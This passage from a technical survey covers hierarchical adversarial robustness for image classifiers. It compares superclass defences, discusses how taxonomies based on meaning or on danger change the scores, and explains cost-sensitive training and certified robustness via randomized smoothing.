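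CHAT also brings small gains at all three budgets against the version of AutoAttack designed to push the prediction into another order. Fine accuracy rises from 16.65% to 17.77% at 4/255, from 9.19% to 10.76% at 6/255 and from 4.97% to 7.08% at 8/255. The average mistake falls by 0.07 to 0.16.

### How much of CHAT's gain is robustness

CHAT also raises clean accuracy, which makes its gains under attack harder to interpret. A network that classifies more images correctly before an attack has more images that can stay correct during it. A better test of robustness is the share of correctly classified images that are still classified correctly under attack. In the ablation, this share falls from 37% to 36% with CHAT.

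The table gives the same calculation for the best networks on the validation images. Each cell shows the result without CHAT, then with CHAT.

| Training | Budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Share of correct images that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free adversarial | 4/255 | 31.40% → 32.84% | 12.33% → 13.36% | 39% → 41% |
| Free adversarial | 6/255 | 24.87% → 27.19% | 7.13% → 8.32% | 29% → 31% |
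| Free adversarial | 8/255 | 19.65% → 23.29% | 4.31% → 6.07% | 22% → 26% |
| TRADES | 4/255 | 23.90% → 29.23% | 11.06% → 13.20% | 46% → 45% |
| TRADES | 6/255 | 21.26% → 27.91% | 7.04% → 9.05% | 33% → 32% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 19.94% → 29.84% | 4.01% → 4.47% | 20% → 15% |

Free adversarial training with CHAT makes correct predictions somewhat harder to flip. With TRADES they become slightly easier to flip, and the whole gain comes from higher clean accuracy. (The last row is odd, because clean accuracy normally falls as the training budget grows. Jeanneret and colleagues suspect that their search for good TRADES settings was too coarse.)

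The severity results support the same conclusion. At 8/255, CHAT lowers the mean distance over all images by 0.34 before any attack and by 0.28 under NHA aimed at the order. At 4/255, the reduction is 0.16 in both cases. So the errors are milder under attack mainly because they were already milder on clean images.

This is still useful, since users benefit from more correct predictions and milder mistakes whatever the reason. CHAT also has no obvious drawback, whereas HAR lowers clean accuracy. But the evidence doesn't show that learning the class tree from the top down makes the superclass much harder to attack.

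### A penalty that keeps related classes together

*Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* starts from a pattern in the weights of adversarially trained networks. Removing the nonlinear parts of such a network leaves a single list of weights for each class. On CIFAR-10, the lists for two animals are similar, while those for an animal and a vehicle are nearly opposite. This pattern is much weaker in networks without adversarial training.

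The paper's defence strengthens the pattern. It derives the superclasses from a robust network instead of having a person define them, then trains a new network with an extra penalty. For each image, the penalty is the squared distance between each class's score and the average score in its superclass. The penalty adds only about 1% to the training time.

On CIFAR-10, fine accuracy under PGD rises from 50.12% to 52.54% at the best point in training, but under AutoAttack it rises only from 46.58% to 47.21%. This 0.63-point difference is within sampling error for 10,000 images. The paper emphasises the gain at the end of training, from 41.90% to 43.21%, but both of those networks are worse than the earlier ones, which a user would normally keep.

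All these results are for fine classes. The paper doesn't test the defence with a superclass attack, though a penalty that pulls the animals' scores together might help most with the superclass. It does report that, on clean images from fine classes a robust network had never seen, the penalty raised superclass accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 82.50% to 84.75%.

### Hierarchical training for CLIP

The newest of these defences, by Dong and colleagues, applies the idea to CLIP, which compares images and descriptions by turning each into a list of numbers called an embedding. Earlier robust versions of CLIP learn to keep the embedding of an attacked image close to that of its fine class's description. Dong and colleagues also train on descriptions of up to five levels of superclasses.

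The method computes an embedding for each superclass by averaging the embeddings of the images in the current training batch whose classes share that parent. For example, it averages the embeddings of wolf and dog images to get one for "canine". The training loss sums the cross-entropies at all levels, with a weight of 1 for the fine classes, 5/6 for the level above, and so on down to 1/6 for the highest level. The attack used in training makes one change to each image to increase this whole sum.

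The embeddings lie in a hyperbolic space, which suits trees because it has much more room near its edge than near its centre. In the version used here, a point halfway to the edge is 1.1 units from the centre, and a point 99% of the way is 5.3 units from it. General concepts such as "animal" go near the centre, and specific ones such as "wolf" go near the edge, where many classes can be far apart.

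Dong and colleagues trained on ImageNet and tested on 15 datasets, using AutoAttack with a budget of 1/255. The middle rows use superclasses in ordinary geometry, and the robust columns show accuracy under an attack on that level:

| Model | Fine, clean | Fine, robust | Superclass, clean | Superclass, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, fine classes only | 52.62% | 37.62% | 61.80% | 47.20% |
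| Superclasses, ordinary geometry | 53.24% | 38.16% | 68.31% | 55.38% |
| The same with extra losses and tuning | 57.67% | 39.90% | 68.75% | 56.04% |
| Superclasses, hyperbolic geometry | 62.14% | 42.72% | 71.68% | 57.13% |

Training on superclasses improves superclass robustness much more than the choice of geometry does. The simplest version, which uses ordinary geometry, already gives 8.2 of the 9.9 points. Hyperbolic geometry mainly helps with the fine classes, where the simplest version adds only 0.5 points.

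As with CHAT, much of the improvement already appears on clean images. Clean superclass accuracy rises by 9.9 points, the same as robust superclass accuracy, so the ratio of robust to clean accuracy rises only from 76% to 80%. The result is still better than HAR's on CIFAR-100, because clean accuracy improves at both levels instead of falling.

Attacking every level during training also improves robust accuracy on the fine classes. It was 40.23% when the training attack targeted only fine classes, 40.88% with a separate attack at each level, and 42.72% with one attack shared across levels. Dong and colleagues don't report superclass scores for this comparison, which would show more directly whether training has to include superclass attacks.

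AoS, which Dong and colleagues published in 2025, uses no taxonomy and reaches 42.18% fine robust accuracy. This is only 0.5 points below the method that uses one, but AoS takes almost twice as long to train. The comparison doesn't include a superclass score for AoS, so a better defence for fine classes might protect the superclass nearly as well.

The taxonomy doesn't have to be very accurate for the fine classes to benefit. When Dong and colleagues gave 200 ImageNet classes a random superclass, fine robust accuracy fell from 44.59% to 43.10%, still well above the baseline's 39.07%. This could mean that the method tolerates errors in the taxonomy, or that part of its gain has little to do with the taxonomy. A run with all the superclasses assigned at random would help distinguish these explanations. Dong and colleagues expect such a model to behave like one without a hierarchy, but report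 no results for it.

The budget of 1/255 is also very small, an eighth of the budget used to test HAR. When the models were trained and tested at 4/255, the hierarchical model had 14.71% fine robust accuracy, compared with 12.96% for the baseline and 14.05% for AoS. Its lead over the baseline shrank from 5.1 points to less than 2. The superclass scores are only for 1/255, so it is unclear how much of the 10-point superclass gain would remain under a stronger attack.

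## How the choice of taxonomy changes the result

All the superclass scores so far depend on how someone chose to group the classes. A different grouping would have changed the scores even if the networks had stayed the same.

### What follows from the grouping alone

As shown earlier, merging superclasses can raise true superclass robust accuracy but never lower it. The accuracy equals the fine score when each class is its own superclass, and it is 100% when all classes share one superclass. This rule can't be used to rank two groupings unless one can be made by merging superclasses in the other.

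A coarse taxonomy can give even a useless classifier a high superclass robust accuracy. A classifier that labels every picture "cat" scores 60% on CIFAR-10, because six of the ten classes are animals and no attack can change its answer. A classifier that always gives the same label would score 20% on the 25-class version of CIFAR-100 and 5% on the full CIFAR-100. Under the superclass attack, the adversarially trained networks of Ma and colleagues scored 72.0% on CIFAR-10, 42.2% on the 25-class version of CIFAR-100 and 24.6% on the full version. The CIFAR-10 network has the highest score, but it is only 12 points above the useless classifier, while the other two are about 20 points above it.

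A superclass score means little unless the evaluator also states the taxonomy, because "superclass robust accuracy on ImageNet" could be measured over 558 groups or over ten.

### One set of attacked images, four groupings

An experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, kept the network fixed and changed only the grouping. One grouping follows where on the body people wear each item. The other three come from t-SNE, PCA and UMAP, standard techniques that place pictures on a flat map so that similar ones tend to lie close together. The researchers drew the groups on each map by eye. The accuracies in the table are calculated from the published relative losses, and each class that the table doesn't list is in a group by itself.

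| Basis of the grouping | Groups with more than one class | No attack | Ordinary attack | Superclass attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place on the body | T-shirt, pullover, coat, shirt; sandal, sneaker, ankle boot | 97% | 56% | 11% |
| t-SNE | T-shirt, dress; pullover, coat, shirt; sandal, sneaker, ankle boot | 96% | 48% | 16% |
| PCA | Trouser, dress; pullover, coat, shirt; sandal, sneaker; bag, ankle boot | 95% | 43% | 20% |
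| UMAP | T-shirt, pullover, coat; dress, shirt, sandal, sneaker, ankle boot | 94% | 32% | 11% |

The ordinary attack does not use the grouping, so the attacked images and their fine labels are the same in all four rows. Superclass accuracy still ranges from 56% to 32%. None of the four groupings can be made by merging groups in another, so the rule above does not determine their order.

The grouping by place on the body looks safest under the ordinary attack but ties for least safe under the superclass attack. This reversal is weak evidence, because the superclass attack covered only 100 images and had no fixed budget. Its changes to the images were also slightly smaller for the UMAP grouping than for the others.

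Choosing a grouping that is hard to attack would raise the score, but the classifier would make exactly the same mistakes. The new groups help only a user who can tolerate confusions within them, so a group that contains dresses, shirts and ankle boots would suit few shops.

### Similar meaning and similar appearance

Similarity in meaning is different from similarity in appearance, although some classes, such as oaks and pines, are similar in both. In *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge*, Abreu, Vaska and Helus (2022) use similarity in meaning in place of penalties set by hand, which become unwieldy as the number of possible mistakes grows. They argue that a car is more likely to react appropriately if it mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist than for a fallen branch.

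One study graded the mistakes of CIFAR-100 networks in two ways, by the length of the path between two classes in WordNet and by the standard superclasses. The two measures gave almost identical trends, which suggests that the choice between them matters little. But both are based on meaning, so their agreement is weak evidence about groupings with another basis.

Adversarial training made the mistakes more severe by these measures. This surprised Abreu and colleagues, because such training pushes a network towards features that people can see, which should match human categories better. Part of the reason may be that the two networks fail on different images. Under a strong attack, an ordinarily trained network misclassifies nearly every image, including those that are easy to place in the right group, while a robust network mostly fails on harder ones. The result is compatible with *Clustering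 Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, which found that robust CIFAR-10 networks are harder to attack across superclasses than within them. A network can resist most attacks of both kinds even if a larger share of its remaining errors are severe.

Meaning and appearance can also conflict. *Addressing Discrepancies in Semantic and Visual Alignment in Neural Networks* (Abreu, Vaska and Helus, 2023) gives the example of a system that separates child-safe objects from dangerous ones. The system must not confuse a spoon with a knife, even though they look alike.

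To study such conflicts, they regrouped 25 CIFAR-100 classes from five superclasses (flowers, furniture, insects, carnivores and vehicles) so that each new superclass has one class from each original superclass. One new superclass contains rose, couch, butterfly, lion and motorcycle. Mistaking a tulip for a rose now counts as a superclass error, while mistaking a rose for a motorcycle no longer does.

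They then tried to teach networks the new groups. They used a diffusion model to blend each training picture towards the other classes in its new group. For example, they blended a butterfly towards a couch and labelled that blend half butterfly and half couch. Under ordinary PGD with an ℓ2 budget, networks trained with blends made a considerably larger share of their mistakes inside the new groups than a network trained without blends, and a smaller share inside the old, visual groups. Both fine and superclass accuracy improved at every budget above zero.

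So training can apparently redirect an ordinary attack towards a group with no visual basis. The study didn't run a superclass attack, so it is unclear whether the prediction would stay in that group under one. An attacker who wants a tulip classified outside its new group can target "rose" or any other flower, and these are probably the easiest targets.

In earlier work, Bertinetto and colleagues found that their training methods became much worse at reducing the severity of mistakes on clean images when they randomised the class tree. Defences that worked with visual groups may therefore do less well when a user needs to separate classes that look alike, such as knives and spoons.

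### WordNet's uneven levels

A more practical problem with ImageNet is that WordNet has no level that works for every class. Park, Wang and Yu (2025), in *Free-Grained Hierarchical Visual Recognition*, found that the ImageNet classes lie between 5 and 19 levels deep. Two groups at the same depth, such as "teddy" and "conveyance", can differ greatly in breadth. About 30% of the classes, including "minivan", also have more than one valid path to the top.

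This affects most of the measures described so far. Cutting the tree at a fixed depth gives some classes a narrow superclass and others a very broad one. If a class has two paths, its hierarchical distance to another class may depend on which path the evaluator follows. The weighted perturbation budget of Muthukumar and colleagues also uses WordNet distances, so it has the same weakness.

Park and colleagues built a tidier tree called ImageNet-3L, with 20 basic classes, 127 subordinate classes and 505 fine classes. They started from the "basic level" of cognitive psychology, the level at which people most naturally name things, such as "dog" or "vehicle". Then they applied several rules:

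- They deleted very abstract groups, such as "entity" and "whole".
- They removed paths on which each group has only one child, and branches with fewer than three levels.
- Where several subordinate groups were possible, they preferred the one with more fine classes, so "parrot" (four) beat "cockatoo" (one).
- They split vague groups such as "women's clothing" into more precise ones such as "underwear".

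ChatGPT suggested refinements, and people reviewed every decision.

In ImageNet-3L, the subordinate groups average about 4 fine classes and the basic groups about 25. The groups in the ImageNet taxonomy that Kumano and colleagues used in their attacks average 1.79. A superclass attack at the basic level of ImageNet-3L would therefore have far fewer ways to succeed, and the same network would probably score much higher.

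To keep its structure tidy, the tree leaves out almost half of the 1,000 classes. The rules favour categories with many close relatives, and ordinary attacks on those categories tend to cause errors within the same group. Park and colleagues designed the tree for recognition and didn't test attacks on it, but it would be a reasonable common standard because it has the same three levels everywhere.

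### Judging generated images at a broader label

Hu and colleagues, whose attack generates an image from a text prompt, use WordNet for a different reason. If the prompt is for a great white shark and the classifier labels the image "tiger shark", the attack shows very little, because the generator can vary the image so freely that such errors are too easy to produce.

One method gives each ImageNet class a broader label and counts an attack as successful only if the predicted class lies outside that label. For a canoe, the prompt is "Realistic image of boat, specifically, canoe", and the attack fails if the classifier predicts another kind of boat. To choose the broader labels, annotators first remove the WordNet groups that are too general. The method then takes the lowest remaining group on each path and drops any of these that lies inside another.

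The next table shows attack success rates, averaged over several classifiers, when the attacker builds the images using a ResNet50 network. The rates include only prompts for which the classifier correctly classifies an unattacked companion image.

| Attack | Exact label | Broader label |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 41.5% | 22.8% |
| AdvDiff | 4.9% | 1.8% |
| SD-NAE | 47.4% | 31.8% |
| VENOM | 34.4% | 34.9% |
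| Hu and colleagues' attack | 62.0% | 47.9% |

Among the four older attacks, SD-NAE performs best with exact labels and VENOM with broader ones. The choice of label level can therefore change which attack looks strongest. The two tests also differ in their prompts and in the attacker's goal, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring rule.

Hu and colleagues need to know whether the classifier has really made a mistake, and a taxonomy based on meaning is well suited to that. This reasoning is sounder than an appeal to harm because it doesn't depend on the assumption that mistaking a shark for a boat is more dangerous than mistaking it for another shark.

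### Whether leaving the superclass is worse

Ma and colleagues assume that mistakes across superclasses have "much more severe consequences" than mistakes within them. This may well be true on average, but many of the most dangerous errors happen between classes with closely related meanings.

A taxonomy that sorts traffic signs by meaning would naturally put all the speed limits in one group. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) simulated an infrared display on traffic signs, including a German 30 km/h sign, and the most common wrong labels included other speed limits. The paper singles out these errors as potentially safety-critical.

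*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) grades every possible confusion in a German traffic sign dataset from 0 to 2, with 2 the most dangerous. It gives a 2 to misreading a 30 sign as any of the six higher limits, but only a 1 to most confusions between a speed limit and another kind of sign. If all speed limits were grouped into one superclass, superclass robust accuracy would count only the second kind of error.

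Mushrooms pose a similar problem, because poisonous and edible species can be close relatives. The death cap and the edible Caesar's mushroom belong to the same genus, so confusing them counts as a mild error under a biological taxonomy. *FungiTastic* (2024), a benchmark for recognising fungi, includes a test that penalises mistaking a poisonous species for an edible one much more heavily than the reverse. Such confusions occur even without an attacker. According to *Fine-Grained Classification for Poisonous Fungi Identification with Transfer Learning* (2024), the winner of a 2023 competition had a confusion rate of 5.31% for poisonous species and 2.05% for edible ones.

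The standard CIFAR-100 taxonomy fits poorly with the ethical reason Ma and colleagues give for caring about superclass errors, which is that datasets may contain sensitive attributes such as ethnicity, gender, disability and age. Its "people" superclass consists of baby, boy, girl, man and woman. Each of the 20 possible confusions among these classes gets the person's age or sex wrong, but superclass robust accuracy counts them all as correct. The dataset has no classes for ethnicity or disability, so the experiments can't address those attributes.

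Even research on the damage from attacks doesn't always grade the wrong labels. Klemenc and Trittenbach (2023), in *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks*, define risk as

$$\text{risk} = P^{\text{dam}} \times C^{\text{dam}},$$

where $P^{\text{dam}}$ is the probability that an attack succeeds without anyone noticing and $C^{\text{dam}}$ is the size of the damage. They treat the damage as a constant. This is enough to compare how easily attackers can fool two models, but a 30 sign read as 120 then counts the same as one read as 20.

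### Taxonomies based on danger

Users can instead group the classes by danger. Ma and colleagues say that a customised hierarchy could deal with sensitive errors, and Kumano and colleagues mention dangerousness as another possible basis for superclasses. The definitions and attacks would work without modification. However, Ma and colleagues used the predefined groups, and Kumano and colleagues used groups based on visual similarity. No published test of a superclass attack appears to have used a taxonomy based on danger.

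The closest example is *Watch out Venomous Snake Species* (2023), which describes a competition metric that divides snake species into venomous and harmless. The metric combines an ordinary accuracy measure with four error rates, one for each combination of true and predicted group. The competition used photographs without adversarial changes, but an evaluator could use the same two groups for a superclass attack.

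The superclass score would probably be lower for such groups than for visual ones. If a harmless snake looks like a venomous one, the attacker's easiest target is outside the true superclass, just as "rose" is for a tulip in the regrouped CIFAR-100.

Another difficulty is that superclass robust accuracy counts a poisonous mushroom labelled edible and an edible one labelled poisonous as equal failures. With two groups, reporting a separate score for each true group solves this. The score for poisonous species would then be the share of their pictures that the classifier labels as poisonous under every allowed change.

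No grouping can represent all of the traffic sign grades. Reading an 80 sign as 50, or a 50 sign as 30, gets a 1 (mild), but reading an 80 sign as 30 gets a 2 (dangerous). If mild confusions must stay inside a group, then 80, 50 and 30 all belong together, and reading 80 as 30 counts as correct. Splitting the group would count at least one of the mild confusions as a failure. The grades also depend on direction, since reading a 30 sign as 50 gets a 2. A cost matrix can represent all of these grades because it has a separate entry for each pair of true and predicted classes.

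## Cost matrices and proven guarantees

A cost matrix $C$ has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, and the entry $C_{jk}$ is the cost of labelling an image of class $j$ as class $k$. Counting superclass errors amounts to using the matrix

$$C_{jk} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } k \in S(j),\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

CIFAR-100 has 9,900 pairs of a true class and a different predicted class. This matrix assigns a cost of 0 to the 400 pairs that share a superclass and a cost of 1 to the other 9,500.

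An attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible looks for the costliest label within the perturbation budget. The average damage over $n$ images is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{z\in B_\epsilon(x_i)} C_{y_i,\,f(z)}.$$

With the superclass matrix this equals $1-R^S$, and if every wrong label costs 1 it equals $1-R$.

Hierarchical distances also form a cost matrix, but a tree restricts the entries in two ways. Its distances are symmetric, so it can't make labelling a malignant growth benign worse than the reverse. They also obey

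$$d(a,c)\le\max\{d(a,b),\,d(b,c)\},$$

so two mild confusions can't add up to a severe one. The traffic sign grades described earlier break both rules. A cost matrix has neither restriction.

### Training against the costly errors

In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Evans (2018) trained networks with such matrices and proved how well the networks resist costly errors. For each image and each wrong class $k$, their method computes a lower bound $J_k$ on the lead of the true class over class $k$, valid for every altered image within the budget. The exact minimum lead is too hard to find because each unit of the network outputs zero until its input turns positive. The method replaces this rule with linear inequalities, which allow somewhat more outputs than the network can produce. If $J_k$ is positive for every class with a cost, no allowed change to the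 image can cause a costly error. The result is a lower bound on robustness, whereas an attack gives an upper bound.

Training adds a penalty to the usual loss. For an image of class $y$ it is proportional to

$$\log\Big(1+\sum_{k} C_{yk}\,e^{-J_k}\Big).$$

A class with zero cost drops out of the sum, so the penalty does nothing to protect against it.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255. The baseline network was trained with the same kind of proof but with equal costs for all errors. It mislabels 31.80% of clean images.

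| Error that has a cost | Test images | No proof of safety, baseline | No proof of safety, cost-sensitive | Clean error, cost-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal labelled as a vehicle | 6,000 | 16.67% | 7.42% | 26.65% |
| Vehicle labelled as an animal | 4,000 | 12.07% | 8.00% | 27.60% |
| Dog labelled as anything else | 1,000 | 57.20% | 28.90% | 30.69% |
| Frog labelled as a bird | 1,000 | 19.90% | 1.20% | 27.88% |

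The first two rows together test robustness at the superclass level. Weighted by the number of images, they show that the baseline provably keeps 85.2% of the test images in the right superclass, although it gives only 68.2% of clean images the right fine label. The rows can't be combined this way for the cost-sensitive networks, because each one protects only one direction.

The baseline's true superclass robust accuracy could be higher than 85.2%, because the proof requires the true class to outscore every class outside its superclass, although it would be enough for any class in the superclass to do so.

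Zhang and Evans also tried asymmetric costs on handwritten digits, to model a forger who raises the numbers on a cheque. Turning digit $j$ into a larger digit $k$ costs $(k-j)^2$, so a 1 read as a 9 costs 64. Turning a digit into a smaller one has zero cost. Cost-sensitive training lowered the average cost from 2.245 to 0.947, while clean error rose only slightly, from 3.39% to 3.47%. The cost for each image is the sum over all the labels that the proof can't rule out. An attacker can obtain only one of those labels, so the averages are upper bounds on the average damage defined above.

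### Who would supply the costs

A matrix for ten classes needs 90 costs, and one for 1,000 classes needs 999,000. Using a taxonomy to fill the matrix takes far fewer decisions, because someone only has to put each class in a group.

Zhang and Evans describe their datasets as toy datasets with no obvious costs and chose matrices to represent different kinds of task. Errors in real applications do have costs, but the people who train the networks usually don't know them. A doctor can say that missing a cancer is worse than ordering an unnecessary biopsy, but it is much harder to say how many times worse, partly because the two errors may harm different people. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, chose a ratio of 10 to 1 for a test on skin lesions.

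Xin and colleagues expect most real cost matrices to be sparse, because people have strong views about only a few critical errors. This would make the matrices manageable to specify, but it also makes it important that the zeros are right. If nobody thought to give an error a cost, training won't protect against it and the score won't count it.

### Certificates from noisy copies

The proofs of Zhang and Evans work only for small networks. Randomized smoothing works for networks of any size, but it changes the classifier. The new classifier makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value, runs the network on each copy and predicts the most common label.

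Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker must move the image to change this vote. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and $p_B$ the probability for the runner-up. The winner stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 norm below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

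The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. It is 0 at 0.5 and 0.84 at 0.8.

The guarantee holds because a small change to the image barely moves the cloud of noisy copies. For a given $p_A$, the votes fall fastest if the boundary of the winning class is flat and at right angles to the change. Moving the image by a distance $r$ then lowers the winner's probability to

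$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma\big),$$

which stays above one half as long as $r<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. No other boundary can lose more votes.

Since nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly, Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and compute a lower confidence bound on that label's probability.
3. If the bound is above one half, treat all the other labels as a single rival, so that $p_B = 1-p_A$, and report the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Otherwise, abstain.

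The chance of reporting too large a radius is at most 0.1%. On ImageNet, 49% of the test images had the right label and a radius of at least 0.5, and 12% had a radius of at least 3. Each image took 110 seconds.

### A certificate for the superclass

The theorem holds for any classifier that labels the noisy copies, so the classifier can be a network followed by a table that replaces each fine label with its superclass. Votes for different kinds of tree then count together.

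Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and noisy copies of a picture get the label "oak" with probability 0.45, some other tree with probability 0.35 and a label outside the trees with probability 0.20. "Oak" is below one half, so the procedure gives the fine label no certificate. "Trees" has a probability of 0.80, which gives a radius of

$$0.5\times\Phi^{-1}(0.80)\approx 0.42.$$

With this procedure, the superclass radius is never smaller than the fine-label radius. Every vote for oak is also a vote for trees, so $p_{\text{trees}}\ge p_{\text{oak}}$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ increases with the probability. The same holds for the estimates if both counts use the same noisy copies.

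The order can fail if the evaluator uses the runner-up's own probability instead of $1-p_A$. Suppose the votes are oak 0.40, trout 0.30 and shark 0.30. Oak wins the fine-label vote with a radius of about 0.07, but fish win the superclass vote by 0.60 to 0.40. Adding up probabilities within superclasses caused the same conflict earlier.

Xin and colleagues avoid it by keeping the fine-label vote and comparing the winner only with the labels that have a cost. For the superclass matrix, their radius is

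$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\max_{k\notin S(y)}\Phi^{-1}(p_k)\Big).$$

They prove that this radius is at least as large as the ordinary radius, because the strongest outside label can't have more votes than the runner-up. It can be smaller or larger than the radius from the superclass vote, which is 0.42 in the oak example. It is 0.18 in that example if all the outside votes go to "truck", and 0.48 if they are spread evenly over ten labels.

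Their tests on CIFAR-10 measure protection for particular classes or pairs of classes instead of superclasses. The table shows the share of images from the protected classes that are certified against the costly errors at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. "Reweighted" methods are standard methods that give those images more weight in training.

| Errors that have a cost | Best standard method | Best reweighted method | Xin and colleagues' method |
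|---|---|---|---|
| One class mistaken for any other | 27.3% | 53.5% | 54.8% |
| Several classes mistaken for any other | 30.2% | 43.3% | 46.8% |
| One class mistaken for any of several others | 45.2% | 75.3% | 80.4% |
| One class mistaken for one other | 58.0% | 80.4% | 92.4% |

Simple reweighting accounts for most of the improvement in every row. The new method helps most when only one kind of mistake matters. In a separate test with one costly pair and a radius of 0.25, the new method certified 93.5% of images, about the same as the 92.4% for Zhang and Evans' method. Its overall accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 61.2% for theirs.

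The results on skin lesions are much weaker. The method certified 34.4% of the sensitive images (apparently the malignant ones), compared with 21.1% for the best standard method. Even without an attack, it detected only 41.3% of the malignant lesions, so a doctor could hardly rely on it.

### Falling back on a coarser label

A system could also give a fine label where it can certify one and a superclass where it can't. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) does this for segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image. The earlier method, SegCertify, applies randomized smoothing to each pixel and abstains where no fine label gets enough votes. The votes are often split between related classes, such as "rider" and "person", which both belong to "human".

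Their algorithm, AdaptiveCertify, works in three steps:

1. It classifies a few noisy copies and measures the gap between the two most probable classes at each pixel. The smaller the gap, the coarser the level it chooses for that pixel.
2. It classifies new noisy copies and replaces each pixel's fine label with the group at the chosen level.
3. It tests whether the leading group's probability exceeds a threshold $\tau$, with a correction for testing many pixels at once. If so, it certifies the group at a radius of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$. Otherwise, it abstains.

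The second step uses new copies because choosing the level and testing it on the same copies would invalidate the test. Moving to a coarser group can only add votes, so the algorithm never abstains more often than the same method with fine labels alone.

Counting certified pixels would reward very coarse labels, so Anani and colleagues use certified information gain. A pixel with a correct certified label $v$ scores

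$$1-\frac{\log G(v)}{\log K},$$

where $G(v)$ is the number of fine classes in the label and $K$ is the total number of fine classes. All other pixels score 0, and the result is the average over all pixels. The street-scene dataset Cityscapes has 19 classes, so a fine label scores 1, a group of two scores 0.76 and a group of six scores 0.39. A label that covers everything scores 0.

The table gives results for 200 images per dataset, with $\sigma=0.25$, 500 noisy copies and a radius of 0.41:

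| Dataset | Pixels without a label, SegCertify | Pixels without a label, AdaptiveCertify | Information gain, SegCertify | Information gain, AdaptiveCertify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 12% | 9% | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| ACDC | 29% | 25% | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| PASCAL-Context | 30% | 26% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| COCO-Stuff-10K | 31% | 25% | 0.53 | 0.56 |

The hierarchy labels 13% to 25% of the pixels that SegCertify leaves blank. The information gain rises by only 0.01 to 0.03, because few pixels change and the coarser labels score lower. The method helps more with stronger noise. At $\sigma=0.5$ and a radius of 0.82, the share of blank pixels on Cityscapes falls from 39% to 28%, and the information gain rises from 0.36 to 0.40.

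A radius of 0.41 is small for a whole street scene, since 0.5 is a typical ℓ2 budget for much smaller images.

*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) uses a similar fallback for whole images, reporting a fine class, its superclass or no class. Its guarantee is statistical and doesn't cover images that an attacker has changed.

### Grouping the answers of a language model

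*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to models that give written answers to questions about a picture. Almost every noisy copy of the picture could produce a differently worded answer, so voting on exact answers would be useless. A second language model therefore sorts the answers into groups, such as harmful and harmless, and the group with the most answers wins the vote.

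The second model can make mistakes. If it puts a share $\epsilon$ of the answers in the wrong group and measures a share $q$ as harmless, the true share is

$$p = \frac{q-\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

When $q$ is above one half, $p$ is at least as large as $q$, so Seferis and colleagues conclude that $q$ is safe to use without knowing the error rate. But the formula assumes that the second model mislabels harmless and harmful answers at the same rate. Suppose 60% of the answers are harmless, and the second model labels all of those correctly but also labels a fifth of the harmful ones as harmless. Then $p$ is 60% but $q$ is 68%, and the certified radius is too large. A fixed class taxonomy avoids this problem because a table gives the superclass of each fine label without error.

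### Certificates without random noise

*Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) certifies superclasses without sampling. It bounds how quickly the difference between any two class scores can change as the image changes. This shows which classes can't overtake which others within the budget. The certificate requires the same set of classes to score highest under every allowed change, and all of them to belong to one superclass. Oak and pine can swap places, for example, as long as both stay ahead of every other class.

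On CIFAR-100, at an ℓ2 budget of 0.141, 32.3% of the test images had such a certificate with the true class in the set. A network trained and certified for single labels reached 28.1%. The 32.3% is a lower bound on superclass robust accuracy, and the true figure is probably higher. If the top label changes among several trees while a truck sometimes ranks second, the prediction stays in the superclass, but there may be no fixed set to certify.

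*Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) uses a related method that computes a range for each class score. If the ranges for "stop" and "yield" overlap, either sign could score higher, so the method can't prove the fine label. If both ranges lie above those of all the ordinary signs, the prediction provably stays among the critical safety signs. The method can therefore prove the group without the extra computation needed to separate the two signs, although the worst case remains just as hard. Marzari and colleagues acknowledge that the grouping depends on the analyst's judgement. Their grouping tolerates reading a stop sign as a yield sign, which seems safe only if the vehicle responds to either by slowing down and stopping.

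### How far the guarantees reach

Smoothing's certified accuracy drops sharply if the network has never trained on noisy images, according to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), and accurate certificates still take many samples per image. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes a notable gap between the robustness smoothing can certify and the robustness estimated from attacks.

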